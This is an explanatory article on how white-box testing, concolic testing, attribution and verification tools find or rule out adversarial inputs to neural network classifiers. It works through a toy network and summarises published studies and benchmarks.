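# What white-box testing and interpretability tools can and cannot show about neural network classifiers

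## What do white-box tools report, and what does an audit need to know?

A neural network classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a row of figures from a loan application, and returns one label from a fixed list. Typical uses are medical diagnosis, fraud detection and malware detection. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, produces the rule that connects input to label, by adjusting a large set of numbers until the program's answers fit a collection of labelled examples. Even the people who ran the training usually do not know what rule those numbers amount to. White-box tools are software for investigating it. They read the numbers inside the classifier and the activity that a given input produces, and return something a person can use, such as an input on which the classifier fails. Developers use these tools to find faults. Auditors also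 have reason to use them, but need different information because they have to tell someone else whether to rely on the classifier.

### A network small enough to check by hand

The numbers are arranged in layers. Each layer consists of units, which many papers call neurons. A unit multiplies each value from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum z through an activation function. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A unit is on when its sum is above zero and off otherwise. The last layer usually has one score per label, and the classifier picks the label with the highest score. With two labels, a single score and a threshold are enough.

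Here is a toy network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

score = h1 − 2·h2 + 0.1

The label is A if the score is above 0, and B otherwise. At the input x = (0.6, 0.2), the sum in the first unit is 0.4, so h1 is on and equals 0.4. The sum in the second unit is −0.2, so h2 is off and equals 0. The score is 0.4 − 0 + 0.1 = 0.5, so the label is A. An input's activation pattern is the list of which units are on and which are off, here (on, off). While the pattern stays the same, the score is a linear function of the input, here x1 − x2 + 0.1. The slope changes only where a unit switches on or off. Several white-box tools rely on this fact.

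The toy network has nine parameters: six weights and three biases. Hong, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness*, tested image classifiers with between 108,262 and about 15 million parameters, which is still small. Even in a tiny network, the weights can be hard to interpret. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives two networks of identical shape, each with three hidden units (units between input and output). In one, every weight is 1, −1 or 0, and a line of algebra shows that the output is the larger of the two inputs. The other has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13. It returns 9.026 for inputs 4 and 9, so it also seems to compute something close to the maximum, but few readers would guess that from the weights.

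### Access to the model, and why code coverage says so little

Black-box access lets a tester choose inputs and see outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations (the value of each unit on a given input) and the gradients (the rates at which an output changes as each input changes). Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, also include the ability to train the model further. They call partial access to the internals grey-box, and introduce the term outside-the-box for access to the training data, documentation and internal test results.

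A black-box tester of the toy network sees the label A at (0.6, 0.2), or perhaps the score 0.5. A white-box tester also sees that h2 is off, that its sum must rise by more than 0.2 before it lowers the score, and that the gradient is +1 for x1 and −1 for x2. A black-box tester who can see scores could estimate the gradient by nudging each input in turn, which takes two extra queries here and 3,072 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. Casper and colleagues point out that many black-box attacks similarly use queries to approximate what white-box access gives directly.

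The term "white-box" comes from software testing, where it means using the source code to design tests. Engineers measure line coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run, and branch coverage, the share of its if-then alternatives that they run. Both measures are nearly useless for a trained network. Written as code, the toy network is three lines of arithmetic, and every input runs all three. If we change the weight −2 to +2, the score can no longer fall below 0.1, so the network returns A for every possible input, but coverage is still 100%.

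In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that for most of the networks they tested, one randomly picked input reached 100% code coverage while fewer than 10% of the units gave an output above the chosen threshold. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who write from two helicopter makers and an avionics firm, observe in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can satisfy structural coverage for a neural network, and that engineers cannot trace individual weights back to requirements the way they trace lines of flight software. Because a network's rule is in its trained parameters, Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023), in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, rank those parameters as at least as important as the code that runs them. These points don't settle whether counting units instead of lines makes for better tests.

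### Four kinds of output

A perturbation budget is the set of changes to an input that a test allows. An adversarial witness is a concrete input within that budget on which the classifier changes its label or breaks a stated requirement. Suppose the budget for (0.6, 0.2) lets x2 take any value but holds x1 fixed. Raising x2 to 0.6 switches h1 off and raises h2 to 0.2, so the score becomes −0.3 and the label becomes B. The input (0.6, 0.6) is therefore a witness. Tools find witnesses by methods such as following gradients or solving constraints.

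A decision-path summary lists the units in each layer that are treated as responsible for a decision or group of decisions. For the toy network, "h1 on, h2 off" is a summary of label A, and it holds without exception because x1 − x2 + 0.1 cannot be negative while h1 is on. A readable summary of a network with thousands of units has to leave most of them out, so someone has to check whether it still holds.

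An attribution is a score for how much an input feature or a unit contributed to an output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a method that uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. SHAP starts with every feature unknown, fills the features in one at a time, and records how much the output changes at each step. Each change depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. With thousands of features there are too many orders to run, so the software estimates the average.

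In practice, the calculation replaces "unknown" features with values from a background set of other inputs. The simplest background is a single input, such as (0, 0), where the toy score is 0.1. Setting x1 to 0.6 first raises the score to 0.7, and then setting x2 to 0.2 lowers it to 0.5, so the contributions are +0.6 for x1 and −0.2 for x2. In the opposite order, x2 contributes 0 and x1 contributes +0.4. The averages are +0.5 for x1 and −0.1 for x2. The method guarantees that they sum to the difference between the two scores, which here is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

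If the background is (0.5, 0.5) instead, the score there is also 0.1, but the same steps give 0 for x1 and +0.4 for x2. All the credit has moved from x1 to x2, although the network and the input have not changed. Both answers are correct, but they compare the input with different backgrounds. Hong and colleagues computed SHAP scores for hidden units against 30 background images, and they list this dependence on the background as one limitation of their results.

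The last kind of output is a proof that no witness exists within a budget. If each coordinate of (0.6, 0.2) moves by at most 0.1, then x1 is at least 0.5 and x2 is at most 0.3, so h1 is at least 0.2. The sum x1 + x2 never exceeds 1, so h2 stays at 0. The score is therefore at least 0.3 throughout the square of allowed inputs, and the label is A for all of the infinitely many inputs in it. A verifier is a program that searches for such proofs. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines a verifier as a tool that either certifies the property or returns a counterexample. On larger networks, it can also run out of time or memory and stop without an answer.

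### Debugging, auditing and three claims

A developer who is debugging wants to find a fault and its cause. Rough evidence is often good enough, because a developer who follows a bad lead loses some time and can then try another. Hong and colleagues, for example, use SHAP scores only to choose which part of the network to search first, and they check every label change with a fresh run on the original model before counting it. A misleading score therefore only wastes computing time.

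An auditor has to support a claim about the model to someone who did not take part in the audit. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against "articulated expectations", with the aim of accountability. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) quotes an older, narrower definition from a software engineering standard by the engineers' association IEEE, in which an audit independently evaluates whether products and processes conform to regulations, specifications and the like. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) covers the most capable general-purpose systems, but its distinction between evaluation and verification is useful for classifiers too. Evaluating a system means measuring or characterising it, while verifying means confirming that a specific claim is true. An attribution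 is a measurement in this sense, whereas a witness or a proof can settle whether a claim is true.

The claims that matter come in three forms: a failure exists, this is why it happens, and no failure of this kind exists. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, arrive at a related division from the practice of the car and aircraft industries. There, trust in a product rests on certification before release, which has to show correct behaviour, and on explanation afterwards, when an investigator must account for something unexpected. In principle the four outputs line up with the three claims like this:

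| Output | A failure exists | This is why it happens | No failure of this kind exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witness | Yes, after a re-run on the model | No | No |
| Decision-path summary | No | Perhaps, if faithful | Only with a proof behind it |
| Attribution | No | Perhaps, if faithful | No |
| Proof | No | No | Yes, within the stated budget |

The claim that a failure exists is the easiest to support, since one good example is enough and anyone with query access can repeat it. But a changed label is not always an error. Hong and colleagues used the first 100 images of a standard test set without removing those the classifiers already got wrong, so some of the label changes may have corrected a wrong answer. They acknowledge this and describe their work as a study of label changes.

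Claims about causes are harder. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes, so that predictions made from it hold up in a test. For the witness (0.6, 0.6), a tool might attribute the switch from A to B to h2. This explanation implies that holding h2 at zero should restore A, and it does, with a score of 0.1. But holding h1 at its old value of 0.4 also gives a score of 0.1 and restores A. Two different explanations pass the same test, even in a network with only two hidden units. An auditor who writes "the failure happens because of h2" is correct but omits the equally important role of h1.

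The third claim covers every input in a set that is usually far too large to test in full. Casper and colleagues point out that, without extra assumptions, a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system. They argue that a thorough understanding of a model's internal computations could provide evidence that a failure mode is absent, but they concede that nobody yet knows how to scale up such understanding. Such evidence would still not be proof. A search that finds no failures counts as proof only if it was exhaustive and its mathematical description of the model was exact. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) applies this qualification to its own tool.

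### Failure by what standard?

All three claims contain the word "failure", but white-box access does not determine what counts as one. At (0.9, 0.8) the toy network has a score of −1.2 and returns B. That output is a failure if the network's owner requires A whenever x1 is larger than x2, but not if the owner has set no requirement. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) similarly defines a bug as a mismatch between existing and required conditions. Somebody has to write down the required conditions, and a version exact enough to check is called a specification. It usually pairs a condition on the inputs with a condition on the outputs. The classifier meets the specification if every input that satisfies the first condition leads to an output that satisfies the second.

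Sometimes engineers can write such pairs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard example, an aircraft collision-avoidance network called ACAS Xu. The network takes five measurements of another aircraft's position and motion and returns one of five advisories. The software's designers formulated nine properties for the network. One is that it must not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Each condition translates into ranges of numbers because each input is already a physical quantity.

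No known condition on pixel values picks out the pictures that show a dog. Bollig remarks that if one existed, "we probably would not need a neural network anymore". Defining which inputs are realistic is no easier. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that the inputs a network will receive in use seldom have a precise mathematical description, so specifications commonly cover only small regions around the training examples. Text has the same problems, and even "a small change" needs a definition because a word can't change by 0.01 as a pixel value can. The definition might be a list of permitted substitutions, but people will disagree about which substitutions keep the meaning.

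Testers instead check properties that don't require a definition of a dog. The most common is robustness, which requires that small changes to an input not change its label. Another is individual fairness. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* checks this by searching for two inputs that differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex, but receive different labels. These are real requirements, but a network can meet them and still be useless. The altered toy network with +2 in place of −2 returns A for every input, so it is robust to changes of any size.

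Some papers try to get closer to the intended meaning. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) proposes a language for rules about visible concepts, such as a rule that an image containing something metallic with wheels and no ears should be labelled truck or car. A second network, trained on images and text, decides whether the image contains wheels, so the rule is only as exact as that network's output. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) starts from the premise that specifications for learned perception modules do not exist, and uses the surrounding system to derive a "perception contract", which bounds the module's output in a given state. The bounds must be wide enough to contain the module's actual outputs in some range of environments, and tight enough that the vehicle provably stays in its lane. The contract therefore specifies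 how wrong the output can safely be instead of what the picture shows. That margin can be determined for a car in a lane, but it has no obvious counterpart for a classifier that sorts job applications.

For such a classifier, people have to supply the standard. Birhane and colleagues treat naming the standard as a separate stage of the audit. They found that standards range from loose principles to numerical thresholds such as the four-fifths rule in hiring, which compares the selection rates of different groups. A precise standard can still be the wrong one. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) cites studies of audits under New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which found that an audit could meet the law's requirements and still assess bias incompletely.

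## How does a tool find an input that flips the decision?

We can compare the ways a tool can search for a witness using the toy network, again at x = (0.6, 0.2), where the score is 0.5 and the label is A. No witness exists if each coordinate changes by at most 0.1, so we allow each to change by up to 0.25. Inputs must still lie between 0 and 1, so x1 can range from 0.35 to 0.85 and x2 from 0 to 0.45.

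With only two inputs, we can work out where the witnesses are. Within this box, the score drops to zero or below only if both units are on, and then it equals 2.1 − x1 − 3·x2. The witnesses therefore fill a thin triangle in the corner where both inputs are large. The corner itself, (0.85, 0.45), has a score of −0.1. A search tool isn't given the location of this region, and a real image classifier has thousands of inputs.

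### Following the gradient

At the starting point the gradient of the score is +1 for x1 and −1 for x2, so the quickest way to lower the score is to reduce x1 and raise x2. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in a single move:

x′ = x + η · sign(∇L)

Here L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's support for its current label weakens, and η is the step size. The step uses only the sign of each coordinate's gradient, so every coordinate moves by the same amount. With η = 0.25, the step leads to (0.35, 0.45). The sums in the two units are now −0.1 and −0.2, so both units are off, the score is 0.1, and the label is still A. Neither unit responds to a small change in the input, so the gradient is zero and the search stalls, even though (0.85, 0.45) is a witness within the same budget.

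Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, recomputes the gradient at each one, and moves any point that leaves the box back to its edge. It also fails from this start, because every step lowers x1 by as much as it raises x2. Their sum stays at 0.8, and h2 switches on only when the sum is above 1. The usual remedy is to start from a random point in the box. Both units are on in one fifth of the box, where the score falls as either input rises, so the steps raise both inputs until they reach the corner and the witness. Each random start therefore has a 20% chance of success, and a few restarts will probably be enough.

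Some test generators follow the gradients of hidden units instead of the gradient of the loss. *Effective White-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Neuron-Selection Strategy* (Lee, Cha and colleagues, 2020) describes the common design, in which the generator picks a few units (ten in the paper's experiments), computes how their combined value changes with the input, and moves the input to raise that value. In the toy network, picking h2 flips the decision in one step. The unit's sum before the activation function rises with both inputs, so a full step moves the input to (0.85, 0.45). Picking h1 moves it to (0.85, 0), where the score is 0.95, which is further from a flip than at the start.

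The choice of units also matters in large networks. Lee and colleagues found that DLFuzz, which picks units by fixed rules, exercised a small network well but exercised less of the much larger image classifier ResNet-50 than a naive random approach did. Their own tool, Adapt, describes each unit by 29 yes-or-no features, such as its layer and how often it has been on, and learns during the test which features to favour. They report that Adapt was on average six times as effective as the other techniques at finding varied adversarial inputs.

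Newer generators combine several kinds of move. *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Sui, 2026) describes a generator that uses gradient steps from random starts half the time, random noise 30% of the time, and jumps towards the limits of the allowed ranges 20% of the time. Its main change is to process a whole batch of images at once on a graphics processor, with a separate budget for each image. Zhang and Sui tested it on six image classifiers with 0.9 to 3.8 million parameters, using more than 400 robustness specifications. The batched version generated up to 40 times as many candidates per second as a version that handled one image at a time, and it found its first witness on each benchmark in about a second or less.

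Batching increased the number of witnesses found by less than it increased speed. On CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, one minute of batched search found 61,527 witnesses. The one-at-a-time version found 14,562, even though it had a minute for each image. On TinyImageNet, another photograph set, batched search found only about 1.5 times as many, despite the 40-fold difference in speed. These totals are also a poor guide to how many separate faults exist. The CIFAR-100 benchmark had only 199 specifications, and whenever an input flips the label, the tool puts it back in the pool with high priority and alters it again, so one flip can produce hundreds of near-copies.

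### Drawing at random

Random sampling needs only black-box access. The tester draws points from the box and runs the classifier on each. In the toy example, the triangle of witnesses covers about 0.7% of the box, so about one draw in 135 flips the label. A hundred draws have a 52% chance of finding a witness, and about 400 draws have a 95% chance, so random sampling is a good method for a network this small.

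Random sampling quickly gets worse at finding flips as the number of input coordinates grows. Suppose a flip requires every coordinate to lie in the top fifth of its range. With two coordinates, 4% of random draws qualify, and with ten, about one in ten million do. Real classifiers seldom need such a specific change, since many different changes can flip a label, but random draws still tend to miss unusual regions.

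In *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018) searched for pairs of similar inputs to which a handwritten-digit classifier responds very differently. They scored each pair by dividing the change in response by the change in input. Among a million random pairs around one image, the highest ratio was 3.23, and most were below 2. A guided search, which tried steps in various directions and kept those that raised the ratio, reached 10.38 without using gradients or a constraint solver. Even simple feedback can therefore improve greatly on random sampling.

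Differential evolution is a black-box method that starts with a population of random changes to the input, combines them to form new candidates, and keeps those that most lower the classifier's score for the label it gave the original input. The search can stall once the whole population has gathered in a region where combining candidates no longer produces better ones.

### Solving for the other branch

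Concolic testing (the name joins "concrete" and "symbolic") treats the classifier as a program with branches. The tool runs the program on an actual input, and alongside each number it keeps a formula that expresses the number in terms of the inputs. Whenever the program makes a comparison, the tool records the condition and which way it went. The toy network makes three comparisons at (0.6, 0.2):

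1. x1 − x2 > 0 is true, so h1 is on.
2. x1 + x2 − 1 > 0 is false, so h2 is off.
3. x1 − x2 + 0.1 > 0 is true, so the label is A.

For each comparison, the tool saves a task for later, which is to find an input that keeps the earlier outcomes, reverses this one, and stays within the budget. It passes a task to a constraint solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of conditions or reports that none exist.

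Suppose the tool first reverses the second comparison. The solver needs a point in the box where x1 is larger than x2 and their sum is above 1, and it might return (0.8, 0.3). When the tool runs the network on that input, both units are on and the score is 0.4, so the label is still A. But the run has taken a new path, on which the last comparison is 2.1 − x1 − 3·x2 > 0. Reversing that comparison describes the triangle of witnesses exactly. The solver might now return (0.85, 0.45), and a final run confirms a score of −0.1 and the label B. The tool needed only two calls to the solver. The flat region that stopped the gradient search did not matter, because the solver doesn't have to move downhill from the starting point.

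The order of the tasks affects how many solver calls the search needs. If the tool takes them in the order they arrive, it begins by reversing the first comparison and gets a point such as (0.4, 0.4), where both units are off and the label is A. The second task opens the useful path as before, but the tool must then try two impossible tasks before the one that leads to the witness, so the search takes five solver calls instead of two. In a network with thousands of units, there may be far more pending tasks than the tool has time to solve, and some of them will be long.

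### Three early tools

Sun and colleagues trace concolic testing to two software-testing tools from 2005, DART and CUTE. Their tool, DeepConcolic, was the first concolic tester for neural networks. It tries to meet coverage requirements, such as having every unit on in at least one test. To switch on a chosen unit, it starts from the existing test that comes closest to doing so. It then looks for the input nearest to that test that turns the unit on while keeping every unit in earlier layers on or off as before. Fixing this on-off pattern makes all the remaining conditions linear, so linear programming, a standard method, can solve the problem.

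The tool checks for changed labels only after it has built the tests, so any witnesses it finds are a by-product. In the toy network, the nearest input that switches on h2 is just past (0.7, 0.3), where the score is about 0.5. This input meets the requirement, because every unit has now been on in some test, but no label has changed. On real networks, Sun and colleagues found adversarial examples, some of which differed from the original by a single pixel or by the smallest possible change in brightness. The rate of adversarial examples depended heavily on how they measured distance. With the every-unit goal, it was 13.93% for the digit classifier when they limited the largest change to any pixel, but 0.53% when they limited the number of changed pixels. For a classifier of small colour photographs, the rate was 0.79% with the first limit and 5.59% with the second. The survey *Coverage-Guided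 Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) still describes concolic testers as focused on covering unit activations, which it calls a relatively shallow representation of a network's behaviour.

DeepCheck, which Gopinath, Zhang and colleagues presented in *Symbolic Execution for Importance Analysis and Adversarial Generation in Neural Networks*, looked directly for inputs that changed the label, but only among those with the same activation pattern as the original. The researchers turned a digit classifier into a program of if-then statements, let one pixel vary, and used a solver to find a value that would change the label without switching any unit on or off. The network had 784 inputs followed by four layers of ten units, and its accuracy was 92%. They tried ten images, one of each digit. Every image had at least one pixel that worked, and there were 126 in total, including 47 in the image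 of a 7. The result surprised them because earlier testing tools had looked for inputs that switched on new units, and so had missed these cases.

They also tested whether a ranking could speed up the search. While the activation pattern is fixed, each output is a weighted sum of the pixels, and the weights are the gradient. Trying pixels from the top left corner onwards, the tool needed between 71 and 516 attempts to find the first flip. When it ranked the pixels by weight times brightness, it never needed more than 21, and for four images the first pixel worked. The ranking is essential for changes to two pixels, where about 307,000 pairs are possible. A shorter account, *Symbolic Execution for Attribution and Attack Synthesis in Neural Networks* by Gopinath, Păsăreanu and colleagues, reports that for nine of the ten images the four top-ranked pixels contained a pair that worked, so the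 solver had to check at most six pairs. Part of this success is due to the images' black background. Its pixels have a value of zero, so multiplying by brightness removes them from the ranking.

The results were less clear on film reviews of 30 words. The classifier reads each word as a list of 30 numbers, and the solver returns numbers that may not correspond to any word. The tool therefore substitutes the nearest real word and runs the classifier again, and sometimes the flip disappears. In one success, the tool replaced "irritating" with "stupid" and "this" with "mode", and the classifier then labelled a negative review as positive. In the 11 reviews for which the researchers report a comparison, choosing words by rank required fewer changes than choosing them at random in seven cases and more in four.

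A failed DeepCheck search proves only that no change to the chosen inputs can flip the label while the activation pattern stays the same. Gopinath and colleagues describe it as a proof that no change to those inputs can flip the label at all, which would be wrong on the toy network. There, the label is always A while h1 is on and h2 is off, so the search fails, but the witness at (0.85, 0.45) flips the label with h2 on.

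Usman, Noller and colleagues (2021) built *NeuroSPF*, which translates a trained network into Java so that Symbolic PathFinder, a mature tool for Java programs, can analyse it. In their demonstration, they let the value of one pixel near the middle of an image of an 8 vary. After 54 seconds, the tool found that raising it from 0 to 218, out of a maximum of 255, changed the label to 9.

The approach is slow. Usman and colleagues timed a classifier with 890,000 parameters as it labelled 100 images. It took 0.1 seconds in its ordinary form, 4.2 seconds as plain Java, and 1,908 seconds (32 minutes) inside NeuroSPF. They say that running the analysis with every input left free will "likely not scale".

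### Concolic testing for Transformers

Hong and colleagues extended the method to Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. Their tester builds on PyCT, a concolic tool for Python programs. PyCT can't follow the inner steps of the numerical libraries that standard Transformer code calls, so the researchers rewrote the calculation as ordinary loops, additions and comparisons.

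The difficult part is attention, in which a Transformer decides how much each part of the input should influence each other part. It computes a row of scores and turns them into positive weights that add up to 1, using the softmax function:

weight of item i = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_n))

The code first subtracts the largest score in the row from every score to keep the numbers manageable. Finding the largest score takes a series of comparisons, which make up most of the branches in an attention layer. In the paper's worked example, an input value v starts at 2, and the comparison 12 > 6v + 6 is false. To make it true, the solver can return v = −3, and the label changes from 9 to 8.

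PyCT cannot express exponentials to the solver, so it "concretises" them, replacing each with the value it had in the current run. If a score is x1 + 1 and x1 is 0.6, PyCT gives the solver exp(1.6), about 4.95, as a constant. The solver uses this constant even when it tries x1 = 0.9, where the true value is about 6.69. Because of this approximation, some of the solver's answers fail to flip the label, and the solver can miss inputs that do flip it. The re-run on the original classifier removes the false alarms but can't recover the missed inputs.

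The second new element is the order of the tasks. Before the search, the tool computes a SHAP score for each hidden unit, and the influence of a branch is the average score of the units connected with it. For ResNet18, an image classifier with shortcuts between layers, it replaces SHAP in the hidden layers with a cheaper estimate: the gradient times the difference between a unit's value and its average over the background images. The priority of a branch is then

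(1 − α) · log10(influence) − α · log10(path length + 1)

where path length is the number of conditions that come before the branch, and a tiny constant, left out here, prevents the logarithm of zero. Long paths mean long formulas and slow solving. Suppose that one branch has an influence of 0.1 and a path length of 999, and another has an influence of 0.01 and a path length of 99. With α = 0, only influence counts and the first goes ahead. With α = 0.6, the value used in the main experiment, the priorities are −2.2 and −2.0, so the shorter path goes first despite its lower influence.

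The main experiment compared the concolic tester with differential evolution on five classifiers, using the first 100 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each method had 900 seconds per image. The concolic tester could change only one of the 3,072 numbers that make up an image, to any value between 0 and 1. The researchers call this limit one pixel, although a pixel consists of three of these numbers.

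| Classifier | Parameters | Flips by evolutionary search (of 100) | Flips by concolic search (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 1 layer | 395,609 | 4 | 46 |
| Transformer, 2 layers | 396,769 | 8 | 54 |
| Transformer, 8 blocks | 108,262 | 9 | 40 |
| ResNet18 | 11,183,562 | 21 | 85 |
| VGG16 | 14,995,146 | 33 | 75 |

In total, the concolic search changed the label in 300 of 500 cases and the evolutionary search in 75. Only the concolic search succeeded in 236 cases, and only the evolutionary search in 11, so a few unusual images can't account for the gap. An earlier draft of the work, *Concolic Testing on Inference Decision Logic of Neural Network Models* (Hong, Yu and colleagues), reported 67 one-pixel and 6 two-pixel flips on a one-layer Transformer and summarised the units that recurred in them as a decision path.

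Although both searches had the same time limit, the comparison is not entirely even. The evolutionary search's success rate levelled off before the 900 seconds were over, and Hong and colleagues think that the search had used up its query quota or stagnated. A version that restarted with a new population might have succeeded more often. The recorded times for the concolic search also leave out the SHAP calculation, which the researchers did not log. They acknowledge that the main results partly reflect parameter tuning. Correcting for these problems could narrow the gap of 225 cases, but the corrections would have to be large to close it.

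### What the attribution scores contributed

To test the ordering rule separately, the researchers ran the same search on the two-layer Transformer with different orders and a longer limit of 1,800 seconds per image. The median times below include failed searches, many of which ran until the limit.

| Order of the tasks | Flips (of 100) | Median time (seconds) | Median path length |
|---|---|---|---|
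| First come, first served | 56 | 467.7 | 746 |
| Influence only (α = 0) | 40 | 1,800.1 | 1,029 |
| Influence and path length (α = 0.6) | 60 | 230.1 | 285 |
| Path length only (α = 1) | 60 | 238.5 | 258 |

Hong and colleagues emphasise the improvement from the first row to the third, which is four more flips in half the median time. Sorting by path length alone (the last row) achieved almost all of this without any attribution. Both gave 60 flips, and adding influence reduced the median time by about eight seconds and the mean by about 4%. Among successful searches, the median was 37.9 seconds with influence and 37.8 without. Influence alone did worse than no sorting, because the branches it favours often come at the end of long paths. The time needed to compute the attribution scores was not logged, and including it may cancel the small saving.

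SHAP also chose the pixel in these runs. All the orderings used the same SHAP-chosen pixel, so the table can't show whether that choice helped. The researchers checked whether the choice was sufficient by itself by putting random values into the pixel. Over 100 random tests, only 1 to 5% changed the label, but these tests take much less time than the several minutes of solving per image. An image file stores each pixel value at one of 256 levels, so trying every level would take 256 runs of the classifier. That would have been a stricter test of what the solver adds, although it would miss any witness that lies between two levels.

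The study also did not include a gradient attack, the most obvious alternative for anyone who has the weights. In the earlier draft, Hong, Yu and colleagues argue that gradient methods need little computation and apply widely but are prone to noise and local optima. The toy network has this problem, but random restarts solve it there. DeepCheck's ranking, which multiplied the gradient by the pixel's brightness, found a pixel that worked within 21 attempts on every image. The same ranking, followed by a sweep through the levels of the top few pixels, would be easy to run on the five CIFAR-10 classifiers. Zhang and Sui do use gradients on image classifiers of roughly this size, but they allow small changes to every pixel rather than an unrestricted change to one number. The evidence so far supports concolic search over one black-box method on a one-pixel budget, but does not show whether it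 beats a gradient attack, which needs less computation.

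## What does a witness prove, and what does finding none prove?

Anyone can check a witness by re-running the model on it, so it doesn't matter whether the tool found it by a lucky guess or by fifteen minutes of constraint solving. The re-run has to use the deployed model, including any steps that resize or round the input before it reaches the network. A search that finds no witness produces nothing that can be checked this way.

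### A changed label is not always an error

Suppose again that the owner of the toy network requires the label A whenever x1 is larger than x2. A search that starts at (0.6, 0.2) and can change each coordinate by up to 0.25 can reach (0.85, 0.45), where the network returns B. This witness is an error because x1 is still larger than x2 there. The earlier witness at (0.6, 0.6) is also labeled B, but x1 equals x2 there, so the change of label doesn't violate the requirement.

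No such rule exists for photographs. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) instead ask the user to define a region around an image in which every input should have the same class, because a person would see no relevant difference. Any change of label inside the region is an error if the original label is right and the region is well chosen, but a region that is too wide may include pictures that show something else.

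The classifier's original label may also be wrong. Hong and colleagues kept misclassified images in their concolic tests. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes two small Transformers that correctly label only about 60% of images from CIFAR-10, the dataset also used in the concolic study. If that study's one-layer Transformer were about as accurate, it would have misclassified about 40 of its 100 starting images, and about 18 of its 46 flips might have started from misclassified images. The true figures could be much lower. Testers can avoid the problem by discarding misclassified images before the search or reporting them separately.

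### Rare failures and unrealistic inputs

A witness shows that at least one failure exists, but not how many there are. In the toy example, witnesses fill about 0.7% of the box of allowed inputs, but a single witness would look the same if they filled half of it. Even knowing that share would not give the failure rate in use, because real inputs aren't spread evenly over the box. The traditional measure of a classifier's correctness, which Huang and colleagues call risk, weights each error by how often the input occurs. Estimating risk requires a representative sample of real inputs, which a search for failures does not provide.

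How much it matters how often a failure occurs depends on the application. Someone trying to get malware past a classifier needs only one input that works, and can choose it. A hospital scanner has no such opponent, so a failure that needs one exact combination of pixel values may never occur there.

Some witnesses cannot occur as real inputs. If a concolic witness has a pixel value between two of an image file's 256 levels, saving the picture rounds the value, and the saved picture may no longer be a witness. The problem is worse for text. The competition's safeNLP benchmark includes classifiers that should recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. Its designers took a sentence, generated paraphrases, turned each into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around the results. The specification requires the classifier to give every point in the box the same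 label. Kaulen and colleagues report that the winning tool found witnesses for 647 of 1,080 such specifications, but each witness is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any sentence.

Small-noise and one-pixel budgets also exclude most natural changes to an image. In the competition's Transformer benchmark, each pixel value can move by at most one level out of 255. Brightening a photograph by 10% moves a mid-grey pixel by about 13 levels, and a different scanner can alter the contrast, sharpness and noise of the whole image together. These changes are far outside the budget, even though a person might hardly notice them. Witnesses and proofs within the budget are therefore weak evidence about how the classifier would handle images from a new scanner.

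Testers can define budgets for more natural changes, but they need a model of how those changes affect the picture. One benchmark uses three-dimensional scans of rooms to calculate how each pixel changes as a camera moves, though it allows only tiny movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another uses a second network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits, and checks the classifier on everything that network can generate within a range. Three tools solved all 72 of these problems in 2025. Their proofs apply to real slanted handwriting only to the extent that the second network imitates it accurately.

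Nor does a witness explain the failure, as the two competing accounts of the flip at (0.6, 0.6) showed.

### Why a failed search proves so little

Random restarts got the gradient search working after it stalled on the toy network. Suppose the owner then adds a defence that rounds each input to the nearest 0.05 before the network receives it. Most small changes to an input now leave the score unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and restarts no longer help. But the network is no safer, because the point (0.85, 0.45) still returns B, as does every input that rounds to it, and random sampling finds a witness at least as often as before.

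This is called gradient masking, and it misled researchers for several years. Some proposed defences rounded or scrambled the input, some added randomness, and some pushed the network's outputs to such extremes that the computed gradients became zero. Standard gradient attacks then failed, and the defences' inventors reported that their classifiers were robust. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially. One of their methods runs the defence as usual but computes the gradient with a smooth approximation in place of the step that masks it. For the toy network, this means computing the gradient as if rounding left the input unchanged, which makes the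 gradients point towards the witness again.

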